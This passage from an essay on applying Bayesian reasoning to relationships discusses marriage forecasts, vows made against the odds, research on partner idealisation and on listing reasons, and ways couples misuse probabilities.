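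The puzzle also shrinks if we ask how Ruth's confidence helps. In the example, it led her to move for Leo's job, raise quarrels early and get to know his family. She can decide to do these things without first raising her credence. Once she has decided, and has good reason to think she will carry it out, her decision is new evidence about the relationship, and 80% is an ordinary estimate that takes it into account.

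In the remaining cases, the other person responds to the belief itself. James described a man who asks for a guarantee before every concession and takes nobody's word without proof, and so misses friendships that a more trusting man would make. Leo might likewise sense that Ruth was acting without conviction. But he can respond only to what he sees, so she loses something only if her doubts show in ways she can't control, as many people's would, a little.

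Leo's expectations matter too. James describes a train full of individually brave passengers who let a few robbers take everything. The robbers can rely on each other, but each passenger fears that nobody would back him up if he resisted. Suppose Ruth and Leo's marriage has a 0.8 chance of lasting if both of them expect it to last, and a 0.3 chance otherwise. If Ruth is hopeful but only 50% sure that Leo is, she should be 55% confident that the marriage will last. If she is 90% sure that he is hopeful, she should be 75% confident. So she has good reason to tell Leo what she expects and to want him to tell her what he expects, and a wedding gives them both an occasion to do so.

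### Promising against the odds

Couples usually make promises at their weddings, and promising to stay faithful for life seems to require believing that you will. Suppose that in couples like Ruth and Leo, each spouse has a 0.8 chance of keeping the vow, independently of the other. If Ruth believes she will keep hers, she seems to be ignoring a one in five chance that she won't, but if she doesn't believe it, she seems insincere. In *The Promising Puzzle*, Anna Brinkerhoff points out that the same difficulty affects promises to be on time or to give up smoking. We could avoid the difficulty by not making such promises, but they are some of the most important ones people make.

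Berislav Marušić argues in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013) that Ruth can promise sincerely and rationally. He holds that when doing something is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. Ruth's sister should look at the statistics, because she can only predict whether Ruth will be faithful. Ruth has to decide, so she should look at her reasons for being faithful, such as her love for Leo and what an affair would do to him. If those reasons are good enough and she decides to be faithful because of them, she may believe that she will be, although a neutral observer with the same statistics would doubt it.

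In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić says he draws on Jean-Paul Sartre for this view of one's own agency and on Strawson for a matching view of trust. He reads both as showing that there is something wrong with looking at people, oneself included, as objects of prediction. A groom who says that, statistically, he will probably be unfaithful by the age of fifty is talking about himself as an observer would.

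Marušić's argument covers only what is up to the person promising. Ruth can decide whether to be faithful, but not whether Leo will be, or whether either of them will fall ill. Both spouses keep the vow in 64% of marriages like theirs. If Ruth may treat her own part as settled, she can raise her forecast only to 80%, because Leo's part is still uncertain. If they each vowed that the marriage would last, instead of vowing to do their own share, they would be promising something that neither controls.

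If a thousand women in Ruth's position are sure that they will keep their vows, 200 of them will be wrong. The average squared error of their predictions will be 0.20, compared with 0.16 if they had all said 80%. Ruth can't answer that she is sincere and the others weren't, because the 80% figure already describes people who mostly meant their vows. To expect better of herself, she would need to differ from them in some way that makes vows easier to keep, such as having kept hard promises before.

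Marušić could answer that Ruth isn't offering her sincerity as evidence, and that she would be making a different mistake if she let other women's affairs decide whether she will have one. That seems right about her decision, but it is less clear that it settles what she should believe. She could resolve to be faithful, refuse to plan for anything else, and still admit that about one in five people who made the same resolution failed to keep it.

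In *Promising to Try* (2015), Jason D'Cruz and Justin Kalef contend that responsible people who see a significant chance that they won't succeed at something typically promise to try instead of promising to do it. They quote Marušić's complaint that it isn't clear what such a promise commits anyone to. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), Marušić adds that if something is entirely up to us, promising to try is always wrong, because it disguises a possible choice as something that might just happen to us. It can also unfairly burden the person who receives the promise.

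Most people would share Marušić's alarm at a groom who vowed to try to be faithful. If Leo made that vow, Ruth would take him to mean that an affair was a kind of accident that might happen to him. D'Cruz and Kalef's view is more attractive in the case of the husband who has been sober for eight months. If he promises never to drink again, his wife may think that he doesn't understand his own condition, and a promise to do everything he can may seem more honest. But that promise also leaves her with a burden, because if he drinks, he can say that he tried, and she will find it hard to show that he didn't. He could reduce that burden by promising specific things he clearly can do, such as going to a meeting every week and telling her the same day if he has a drink.

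A person who has made a promise can still use predictions about himself to plan. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require taking account of the ways they predictably go wrong. White defends this against the objection that someone who predicts his own free choices is evading responsibility for them. Suppose Leo knows that he flirts recklessly when he drinks at conferences. He could warn Ruth that he will probably flirt, which would use the prediction as an excuse, or he could decide not to drink there, which would use it to keep his vow. If he refused to make the prediction because he had already decided to be faithful, he would be more likely to break his vow.

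### How couples rate their own chances

People about to marry don't seem troubled by the odds of divorce. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* describes research in which people underestimate their own likelihood of divorce even when they know the base rate in their society.

A couple who think their risk of divorce is below average may be right. Suppose that 40% of marriages end in divorce, but that half of all couples have a 10% risk and the other half a 70% risk. The lower-risk couples would be right to think themselves much safer than average. The mistake shows only in the whole group. If every couple put its own risk at 5%, their forecasts would be 35 points too low on average, and some couples would have to be wrong even if nobody could tell which ones.

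Hope may improve a couple's chances, as Ruth's does, but if most couples are hopeful when they marry, the base rate already includes that benefit. Suppose that 60% of marriages last and that 95% of couples expected theirs to. Even if all the doubtful couples broke up, only 60 of every 95 hopeful couples, or 63%, would have stayed together. Ruth can't start from 60% and raise her estimate to 80% because she is hopeful, since nearly everyone in the statistic was hopeful too.

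Ruth would still have good reason to hold on to hope if the few doubtful couples mostly break up, because losing it could then be very damaging. But hope would protect her from a risk well above average without bringing her risk much below average.

### Whether a favourable view makes itself true

Psychologists have mostly studied a related optimism, about the partner rather than the marriage's chances. Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, asked both members of 98 dating couples and 82 married, engaged or cohabiting couples to rate themselves, their partners, a typical partner and an ideal partner on a range of good and bad qualities. Since nobody could measure what the partners were really like, the researchers used each person's self-ratings as a benchmark, and treated whatever these did not explain in the other partner's ratings as that partner's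 own construction. They argued that this benchmark was conservative, because people usually flatter themselves.

People generally saw their partners more favourably than the partners saw themselves. They were happier in the relationship when they idealised their partners and when their partners idealised them. Murray and colleagues thought that people see their partners partly as they wish them to be. For instance, someone might see a partner's stubbornness in an argument as integrity.

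Murray and colleagues note that people may know their partners better than the partners know themselves, in which case "illusion" would be the wrong word. They answer that people's ratings of their partners reflected the raters' own self-images and ideals, which is more likely to come from wishful thinking than from insight. This is reasonable, but someone who chose a partner close to her ideal would give similar ratings without any wishful thinking.

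Another theory holds that couples do best when each partner's view of the other matches the other's view of themselves. Conley and colleagues (2009), in *A Test of Positive Illusions Versus Shared Reality Models of Relationship Satisfaction*, compared the two theories using surveys that American couples filled in during 1978 and 1979. The sample included 4,287 married couples, 645 heterosexual couples living together, 969 gay couples and 784 lesbian couples. In all four groups, people were more satisfied if they rated their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. The researchers had wondered whether gay and lesbian couples, who faced far more hostility, might depend more on flattering views or more on accurate ones, but the pattern was much the same.

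The survey gave little support to the theory of shared views, but it didn't test the theory fully. Partners' descriptions of each other agreed too little for the researchers to build a measure of agreement, so they couldn't check whether couples who agreed more were happier. They had expected some agreement because other researchers, including Murray and colleagues, had found it.

Neither study shows that idealising a partner makes people happier, because the couples answered all the questions at the same time. A contented person tends to rate her partner highly on most things, so her happiness may have produced the flattering ratings.

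Following couples over time helps with this. In *The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships* (1996), the same three psychologists measured idealisation and well-being in dating couples three times in a year. Relationships were most likely to last when the partners idealised each other most, even when there were conflicts and doubts. People who idealised each other more at the start also reported larger gains in satisfaction over the year, and larger falls in conflict and doubt. They also came to see themselves as their partners saw them. The researchers concluded that these couples were creating the relationships they wished for.

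They also called the couples "prescient", but a prescient person foresees what will happen and needn't cause it. Suppose that half of a thousand couples are well suited and have an 80% chance of lasting, and the other half are badly suited and have a 30% chance. Most couples can tell which kind they are, so 90% of the well-suited couples and 10% of the others are hopeful. Hope itself has no effect on whether a couple lasts.

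| | Well suited | Badly suited | Share that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hopeful couples | 450 | 50 | 75% |
| 500 doubtful couples | 50 | 450 | 35% |

A researcher who measured hope at the start and checked later who was still together would find a gap of 40 percentage points between the more and less hopeful couples. Later success can't have caused the earlier hope, but the gap comes entirely from how well suited the couples were. Ruth would find the same pattern among her friends, but she couldn't learn from it whether becoming more hopeful would improve her marriage.

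Researchers can better judge whether hope itself helps a relationship by comparing couples who were equally satisfied and quarrelled equally often at the beginning, but they can never be sure that they have measured everything the couples knew about themselves. The finding that people grew into their partners' flattering views could mean that these views fulfilled themselves, or that some partners had been right all along and the person caught up with them. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to make some randomly chosen couples more hopeful and compare them with the rest.

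*Positive illusions in marital relationships* reports a longer study, which questioned 168 newlywed couples four times over 13 years. It also used a better benchmark than self-ratings. Spouses counted as idealising each other if they thought their partner more agreeable than one would expect from how often the partner did agreeable and disagreeable things. Spouses who idealised each other were more in love at various points in the marriage, and those who did so as newlyweds were less likely to see their love decline. But idealising each other as newlyweds did not predict whether they divorced.

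With 168 couples, the study could have missed a modest effect on divorce. Dating couples can also part more easily than married ones, who may stay together for their children or because they can't afford two homes, so a flattering view may matter more before marriage than after it. Still, the divorce result is the most relevant to Ruth's forecast, and it gives little support to the idea that seeing Leo in a good light would raise their chance of staying married from 0.3 to 0.8.

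Studies of idealisation measure something slightly different from a forecast. A woman can think her husband kinder than he is and still expect him to leave her, or see his faults clearly and be sure they will grow old together. The studies provide a good deal of evidence about how idealisation relates to happiness, but to learn whether confidence in a marriage helps it last, researchers would have to ask couples what they expect.

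## Deciding when to reason this way at all

A forecast of her marriage can help Ruth plan, but Bayesian rules don't require her to make one. They determine only how confident she should be, given her evidence. She might reach that confidence by arithmetic, or by knowing Leo well and thinking about him sensibly.

### A test of beliefs and a way of forming them

Philosophers mostly offer the Bayesian rules as a standard for judging a person's credences, however she came by them. Popular writers also recommend a method, which is to estimate a prior and two likelihoods and then multiply. Someone can accept the standard without using the method. Similarly, most people eat roughly the same amount from day to day without counting calories, but a nutritionist can still use calories to judge whether they eat too much.

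People sometimes do worse when they try to state a figure. *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004), a review of research on how well people know their own minds, describes how walkers on rough ground adjust their steps to the slope quickly and accurately, but tend to overestimate when asked how steep a hill is. Joggers give a steeper figure when they are tired from a long run, yet they can still tilt a board accurately to match the hill.

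A husband may respond well to his wife's moods without knowing how often she sighs when she is annoyed, just as a walker may judge a slope well without knowing its angle. The comparison is weaker for a question such as whether she is having an affair, because the husband may never find out whether he was right, while the walker finds out at every step.

Calculating also has drawbacks in a relationship that it doesn't have on a hill. It takes time and requires figures that nobody has, and a partner who hears about it may be hurt. Nobody meets the full Bayesian standard, so the practical question is which habits bring a person closer to it. Arithmetic is only one of them, and the jealous husband could do the arithmetic correctly and still be unreasonable.

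People who accept the Bayesian standard without doing the calculations may excuse almost any opinion by saying "I don't calculate, I just know him." But parts of the standard can be applied without numbers. A wife judging whether her husband is faithful can ask whether a faithful husband might well have done the same thing, or whether the opposite news would have shifted her belief the other way. If she refuses to ask even these questions, she is rejecting the standard as well as the calculation.

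### Falkovich's case against calculating in love

Rationalists disagree about how far the method suits relationships. In *Coupling for Decouplers* (2025), Jacob Falkovich answers a long-time reader who complained that his new dating blog had no numbers, such as rough estimates of how many more partners a person could find by relaxing one requirement. Falkovich replies that written models of the dating world do little good. He introduces the series of the same name, in which the essay appears, as an account of why dating calls for a different approach to knowledge and action from the one usual on LessWrong.

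"Decoupling" is the ability to set aside context and personal experience and follow formal rules. Falkovich thinks it served rationalists well at the start of the COVID pandemic, when they took an "outside view", reasoning from similar cases as detached observers. He holds that "in dating, there's only the inside view", the view of someone with hopes and fears about the matter.

Reasoning from reference classes has several limits when people want to know whether they are compatible. No reference class is narrow enough to guarantee that they are. Nobody would want a partner who would be just as happy with anyone else in the class. Wishing to be compatible can also lead people to act in ways that make them so, and fearing that they aren't can make them incompatible.

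The speed-dating research supports part of this, since the students' questionnaires didn't predict who would particularly want whom. But Bayesian reasoning requires only a probability, which a group rate can inform without guaranteeing anything. Falkovich also makes the much stronger claim that two people who each believe they are special to the other are compatible, whatever the population statistics. The 13-year study of newlyweds gives this claim little support, because couples who idealised each other at the start were no less likely to divorce.

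Falkovich's main example concerns a friend he calls Bob, who noticed an attractive woman, "Alice", at a brunch Falkovich hosted. Instead of trying to find out about her himself, Bob texted Falkovich the next day to ask whether she was single. She was, but when Falkovich asked to pass on her number, she replied with a curt "no thank you". Falkovich thinks Bob had treated the matter as a scientific question, which anyone could answer and which would have the same answer for everyone. But whether Alice would go out with Bob depended on how he approached her. If he had talked to her and impressed her, it might hardly have mattered whether she was single. If she wasn't, she might have become single soon afterwards or introduced him to her friends.

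Invented figures help separate what this shows about the standard from what it shows about the method. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice is single. If he talks to her at the brunch, he has a 20% chance of a date if she is single and a 2% chance if she isn't. If he asks the host the next day, he has a 4% chance if she is single, and he gives up if she isn't. Overall, he has an 11% chance of a date if he talks to her and a 2% chance if he asks the host.

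A careful Bayesian would therefore have talked to Alice. Good's theorem recommends gathering more evidence before deciding only when the evidence is free, and by asking the host, Bob lost his chance to make an impression. He misapplied the theorem, so the story doesn't count against Bayesian reasoning as a standard. It is also only one story, and Alice might have turned him down after a long conversation. But it does count against Bayesian reasoning as a method, because Bob wasn't talking to Alice while he worked out these percentages over brunch.

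Falkovich considers the objection that dating is just hard to model, and that a person who knows what he wants can choose whatever techniques work. He answers that people don't know what they want. Ten minutes before Bob saw Alice, he had no wish for a date with her, and ten minutes into the date he would have wanted something different. With a complete list of desirable traits, he would have searched a database instead of crossing the room to a woman he knew almost nothing about. A relationship changes who people are and what they want, and Falkovich thinks nobody can love a person while seeing them only through a checklist written beforehand.

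This seems to be his best argument, because it would hold even if Bob's probabilities were perfect. If living with Alice would change Bob's tastes, he has to decide whether to judge that life by his current tastes or by the ones he would acquire, and the laws of probability don't settle which. But the difficulty is limited because some wants are fairly stable. For example, a person who is sure she wants children has good reason to find out early whether a partner does.

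### Replies from other rationalists

One reader who commented on Falkovich's essay took it as advice to stop modelling and get more practice. The reader agreed that some people need that advice, but thought the purpose of a good model is to reduce the number of attempts needed. There are so many things to try that a person with no idea where to look may never try the right one. The reader reported that years of practice had built technical skill in bed without making a partner want sex more often, and that the partner's own suggestions were misleading. Another writer's general account of the subject then gave the reader roughly the right idea of what to try, and a few attempts were enough.

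In Bayesian terms, the model supplied a prior about what would work. If only one of fifty options works, trying them in random order takes about 25 attempts on average, which is more than most couples have the patience for. A model that correctly narrows the list to five reduces the average to three. The reader made much the same point about not knowing what you want, since it is easier to discover your own wishes if you know what people typically wish for.

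Falkovich writes that rationalists "found" that every part of the brain makes Bayesian updates to reduce errors in its predictions. He says the brain does this with large models centred on the person rather than by judging separate claims, and often by acting to make a prediction come true. On this view, a rationalist who sits back and assesses propositions is working against the way the brain naturally learns. One reader objected that this was a speculative theory, not a finding, and that people who asked for a more concrete model and stronger evidence had heard only that it needed more research. Another replied that it was still the best guess of those working on it, in a field that moves slowly.

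In *Everything is Predictable*, a review of Tom Chivers's book about Bayesianism, Blanchard (2026) takes a position between them, describing the "Bayesian brain" as a family of theories that have been fruitful in many ways and overhyped in others. Falkovich's advice doesn't really need the theory. Even if the theory is true, people also benefit from doing long division, which no part of the brain evolved to do.

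Blanchard thinks that most people would benefit from understanding Bayes' rule, but he complains that Chivers calls ideas Bayesian when they are only loosely related to it. The same could be said of much of the earlier rationalist advice about relationships, which is mostly good but which a couple could follow without estimating a probability. It urged couples to talk calmly about what they would do if a business failed or one of them cheated. It told people to notice what a partner regularly does and expect more of the same, and to treat statistics about men and women as evidence about a partner rather than proof. It also warned against punishing a partner for raising an awkward subject, such as wanting to go out while the other is in bed with flu.

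Some rationalists have used statistics to write about dating. Falkovich names the blogger Zvi among those who have said very little on the subject, but in *Dating Roundup #1* Zvi estimated from survey data that fewer than 20% of single people go on more than one first date in a year, and he advised readers not to leave dating to fate. That statistic about strangers led him to nearly the same advice that Falkovich gives Bob.

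Defenders of explicit probabilities in everyday life often recommend them only for important decisions with a fairly clear goal, where the usual rules of thumb don't help. They also value the method for separating disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about what matters. Suppose a couple are arguing about whether to move to another city for her job. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she will still like the job in two years and she thinks it is 80%, they can look for evidence. If they both say 80%, they must differ about how much the job is worth to them, and more research on the job won't settle the argument.

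Critics answer that this approach favours whatever is easy to put into words. A person may rightly sense that something is wrong with a plan without being able to name a specific problem. The approach can also mislead someone trying to understand a partner who doesn't reason this way. If a husband asks which belief would justify his wife's decision to visit her mother, he may invent a calculation she never made. Some people also do well by being more confident than their evidence warrants, and there is still little good evidence that habitual calculation improves people's lives.

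### What happens when people list their reasons

The critics' worry about words has some experimental support. In *The Paradox of Choice*, Schwartz describes a study by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues of people in steady relationships. All of them rated how well the relationship was going, but one group first listed their reasons for feeling as they did about their partner. The ratings of people who hadn't listed reasons better predicted whether the couple would still be together about six months later.

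Wilson and Dunn attribute such results to people's limited access to the causes of their own feelings. When people are asked why they feel as they do, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. They don't notice that these are incomplete, so they adopt the attitude the reasons imply, at least for a while. A woman might love a man largely because he puts her at ease, but find it easier to write that he is well read and bad with money.

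Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people later regret choices they make in this state. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their choice of university and degree. All rated the posters from 1 to 9, then privately chose one to take home. Two to six weeks later, a researcher phoned 40 of them to ask whether they had hung their poster and how much they liked it.

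| | Wrote about something else | Listed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose a painting | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (in standard units; the average is about zero) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

Both groups had liked their posters about equally when they chose them. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the students who listed reasons changed their minds, then returned to their original tastes. The experiment was small, and choosing a poster is easier to reverse than a marriage.

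In earlier work, Wilson and colleagues reported that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing them, while knowledgeable people didn't. If that holds for love, listing reasons would unsettle a new couple more than a couple married for thirty years. In a 1991 experiment, people who analysed why they liked various jams agreed less with experts' ratings. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of that work, adds that analysis might help people whose first preferences were poor. Someone strongly drawn to a cruel partner might therefore benefit from writing out the reasons for and against him.

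Some follow-up work has looked at romantic relationships. In *Introspection on Romantic Relation Generates Attitudinal Change* (2013), researchers asked 24 people who had been with their partners for more than two years to list and discuss their motives for being in the relationship, and to rate their satisfaction, over three sessions. Judging by its title, the study found the same kind of effect, but 24 people are too few to show how large or common it is.

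Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *How Do I Love Thee?*, Slatcher and Pennebaker asked one member of each of 86 dating couples to write on three consecutive days about either their deepest thoughts and feelings about the relationship or their daily activities. Those who wrote about the relationship were significantly more likely to still be dating their partner afterwards.

Part of the explanation may be that these people wrote about what they felt, while Wilson's participants had to justify it. Wilson and Dunn cite several studies in which focusing on a feeling, rather than its causes, made it a better guide to later behaviour. But they also report that people who wrote about painful experiences benefited more if they increasingly used words about causes and understanding. Asking "why" may therefore help someone make sense of something bad that has happened, but mislead someone who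 is trying to find out how she feels.

These experiments didn't ask anyone to estimate a probability, so they bear only indirectly on the Bayesian method. They are most relevant to questions such as "Do I love him?", where the feeling itself is in doubt. A suspicion of an affair concerns a fact. The known mistake there is to ignore how likely the evidence would be if the partner were innocent, and deliberately asking that question can correct it. But analysing reasons may make factual forecasts worse too. Wilson and Dunn mention a study in which sports fans predicted basketball results less accurately after doing so.

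Someone who wants to use her feelings as evidence should note how she feels before she starts explaining why. Lee, Rogge and Reis (2010) suggest that quick associations, such as how readily a person links a partner with good or bad things, may reveal a failing relationship earlier than what the person says about it.

### Making explicit reasoning safer

Someone who decides to calculate can avoid some mistakes by using natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in one imagined group, such as Silver's 10,000 couples. The wife whose husband started coming home late on Thursdays could imagine 1,000 husbands like hers. On her earlier figures, 40 are having affairs, and 8 of those start coming home late. Of the 960 faithful husbands, 48 also start coming home late. So 8 of the 56 late husbands, or about 14%, are having affairs.

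People who compare the 20% of unfaithful husbands who start coming home late with the 5% of faithful ones can easily forget that the two groups differ greatly in size. Natural frequencies are counts, so they already include the group sizes. Switching from percentages to counts roughly tripled the share of correct answers in the mammogram problem, though more than half were still wrong. Natural frequencies don't make the guesses behind them more accurate, but they do make an odd guess easier to notice. For example, a wife may hesitate to say that only 5 of the 960 faithful husbands would ever be late.

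Another aid is to write estimates down before looking at the evidence, because memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Medical Xpress' *Is your relationship moving toward marriage?* (2014) describes University of Illinois research on dating couples. Couples who had moved towards marriage accurately remembered how committed they had been at each stage. Those whose commitment had stalled or declined remembered much less accurately, perhaps because they wanted to feel that they were making progress. Someone's memory of what she thought of her partner a year ago may be distorted in the same way by what she now wants to believe.

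Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration, publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. Blanchard illustrates the need for it with a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence that people could sense the future. Bem had used much the same methods as other psychologists, who often ran a test in several related ways and reported whichever gave the strongest effect. That distorts the conclusion whether or not the statistics are Bayesian. A suspicious wife can make the same mistake when she interprets a month of her husband's behaviour. If she first writes down what she would expect to see if her suspicion were true and if it were false, she will find it harder to treat whatever happens as confirmation.

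A written record also lets her check how reliable her estimates are, by seeing whether things she called 30% likely happened about three times in ten. It would be safer for her to practise on subjects such as whether the builders will finish on time, because her husband might find a notebook of percentages about him.

Trying several priors shows how much of the answer comes from the evidence. From priors of 1%, 4% and 10%, the late Thursdays lead to credences of 4%, 14% and 31%. In the earlier example, where finding out for certain would damage the marriage, checking was worthwhile only above about 23%, so the wife should check only if her prior is 10%. If she also varies the likelihoods, and the late evenings are only twice as likely with an affair as without one, even the 10% prior leads only to 18%, and she should not check. Checking therefore makes sense only if she assumes both the highest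 prior and the higher likelihood ratio. If the answer had kept changing, she would have learned that her evidence couldn't settle what to do.

### Signs of misuse

False precision is the easiest misuse to spot. A man might guess that one person in fifty is clever enough to interest him, that one in three of those would be good company, and that he would be attracted to 5% to 20% of that smaller group. He concludes that between 1 in 750 and 1 in 3,000 people would suit him. But if each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, then even using 10% for attraction, the answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 190 to 1 in 12,000. He has also assumed that he meets people at random. All he knows is that very few people would suit him, so he should meet more people or reconsider what he is asking for.

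People often give an unpleasant possibility a small round probability, such as 1%, because they feel they can't rule it out, and then multiply it by how terrible the outcome would be. A husband who does this with the thought that his wife married him for his money can make a groundless worry look like a calculated risk. He should ask whether he has any evidence for the worry before he acts on it.

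Figures chosen to fit a mood are harder to recognise, because each of them can look reasonable. Suppose that after a quarrel the wife raises her estimate of how many unfaithful husbands would start coming home late from 20% to 40%, and lowers her estimate for faithful ones from 5% to 2%. Neither change seems dramatic, but together they raise the likelihood ratio from 4 to 20 and her credence from 14% to 45%. She has learned nothing new about his Thursdays, so the increase reflects her temper. She can redo the calculation a few days later, or ask what figures she would accept from a friend in the same position.

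One partner can also use probabilities against the other. In "There's a 90% chance you'll forget, so I'll do it myself," the figure makes an ordinary complaint sound like a measurement, so the other person has to argue about the percentage instead of saying what happened last time or why. If one partner is much better at arithmetic, that partner will tend to win whether or not they are right. An honest estimate is open to correction by the person it concerns, who usually knows things the estimator doesn't. Someone who has never lowered a figure after hearing their partner's side is probably using it to end the conversation.

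Some probability enthusiasts recommend that people who disagree about a forecast bet on it, because a bet discourages empty talk. This can work well between colleagues. But a wife who bets her husband that he will start drinking again stands to gain if he does, and he will know that whenever she asks about his day.
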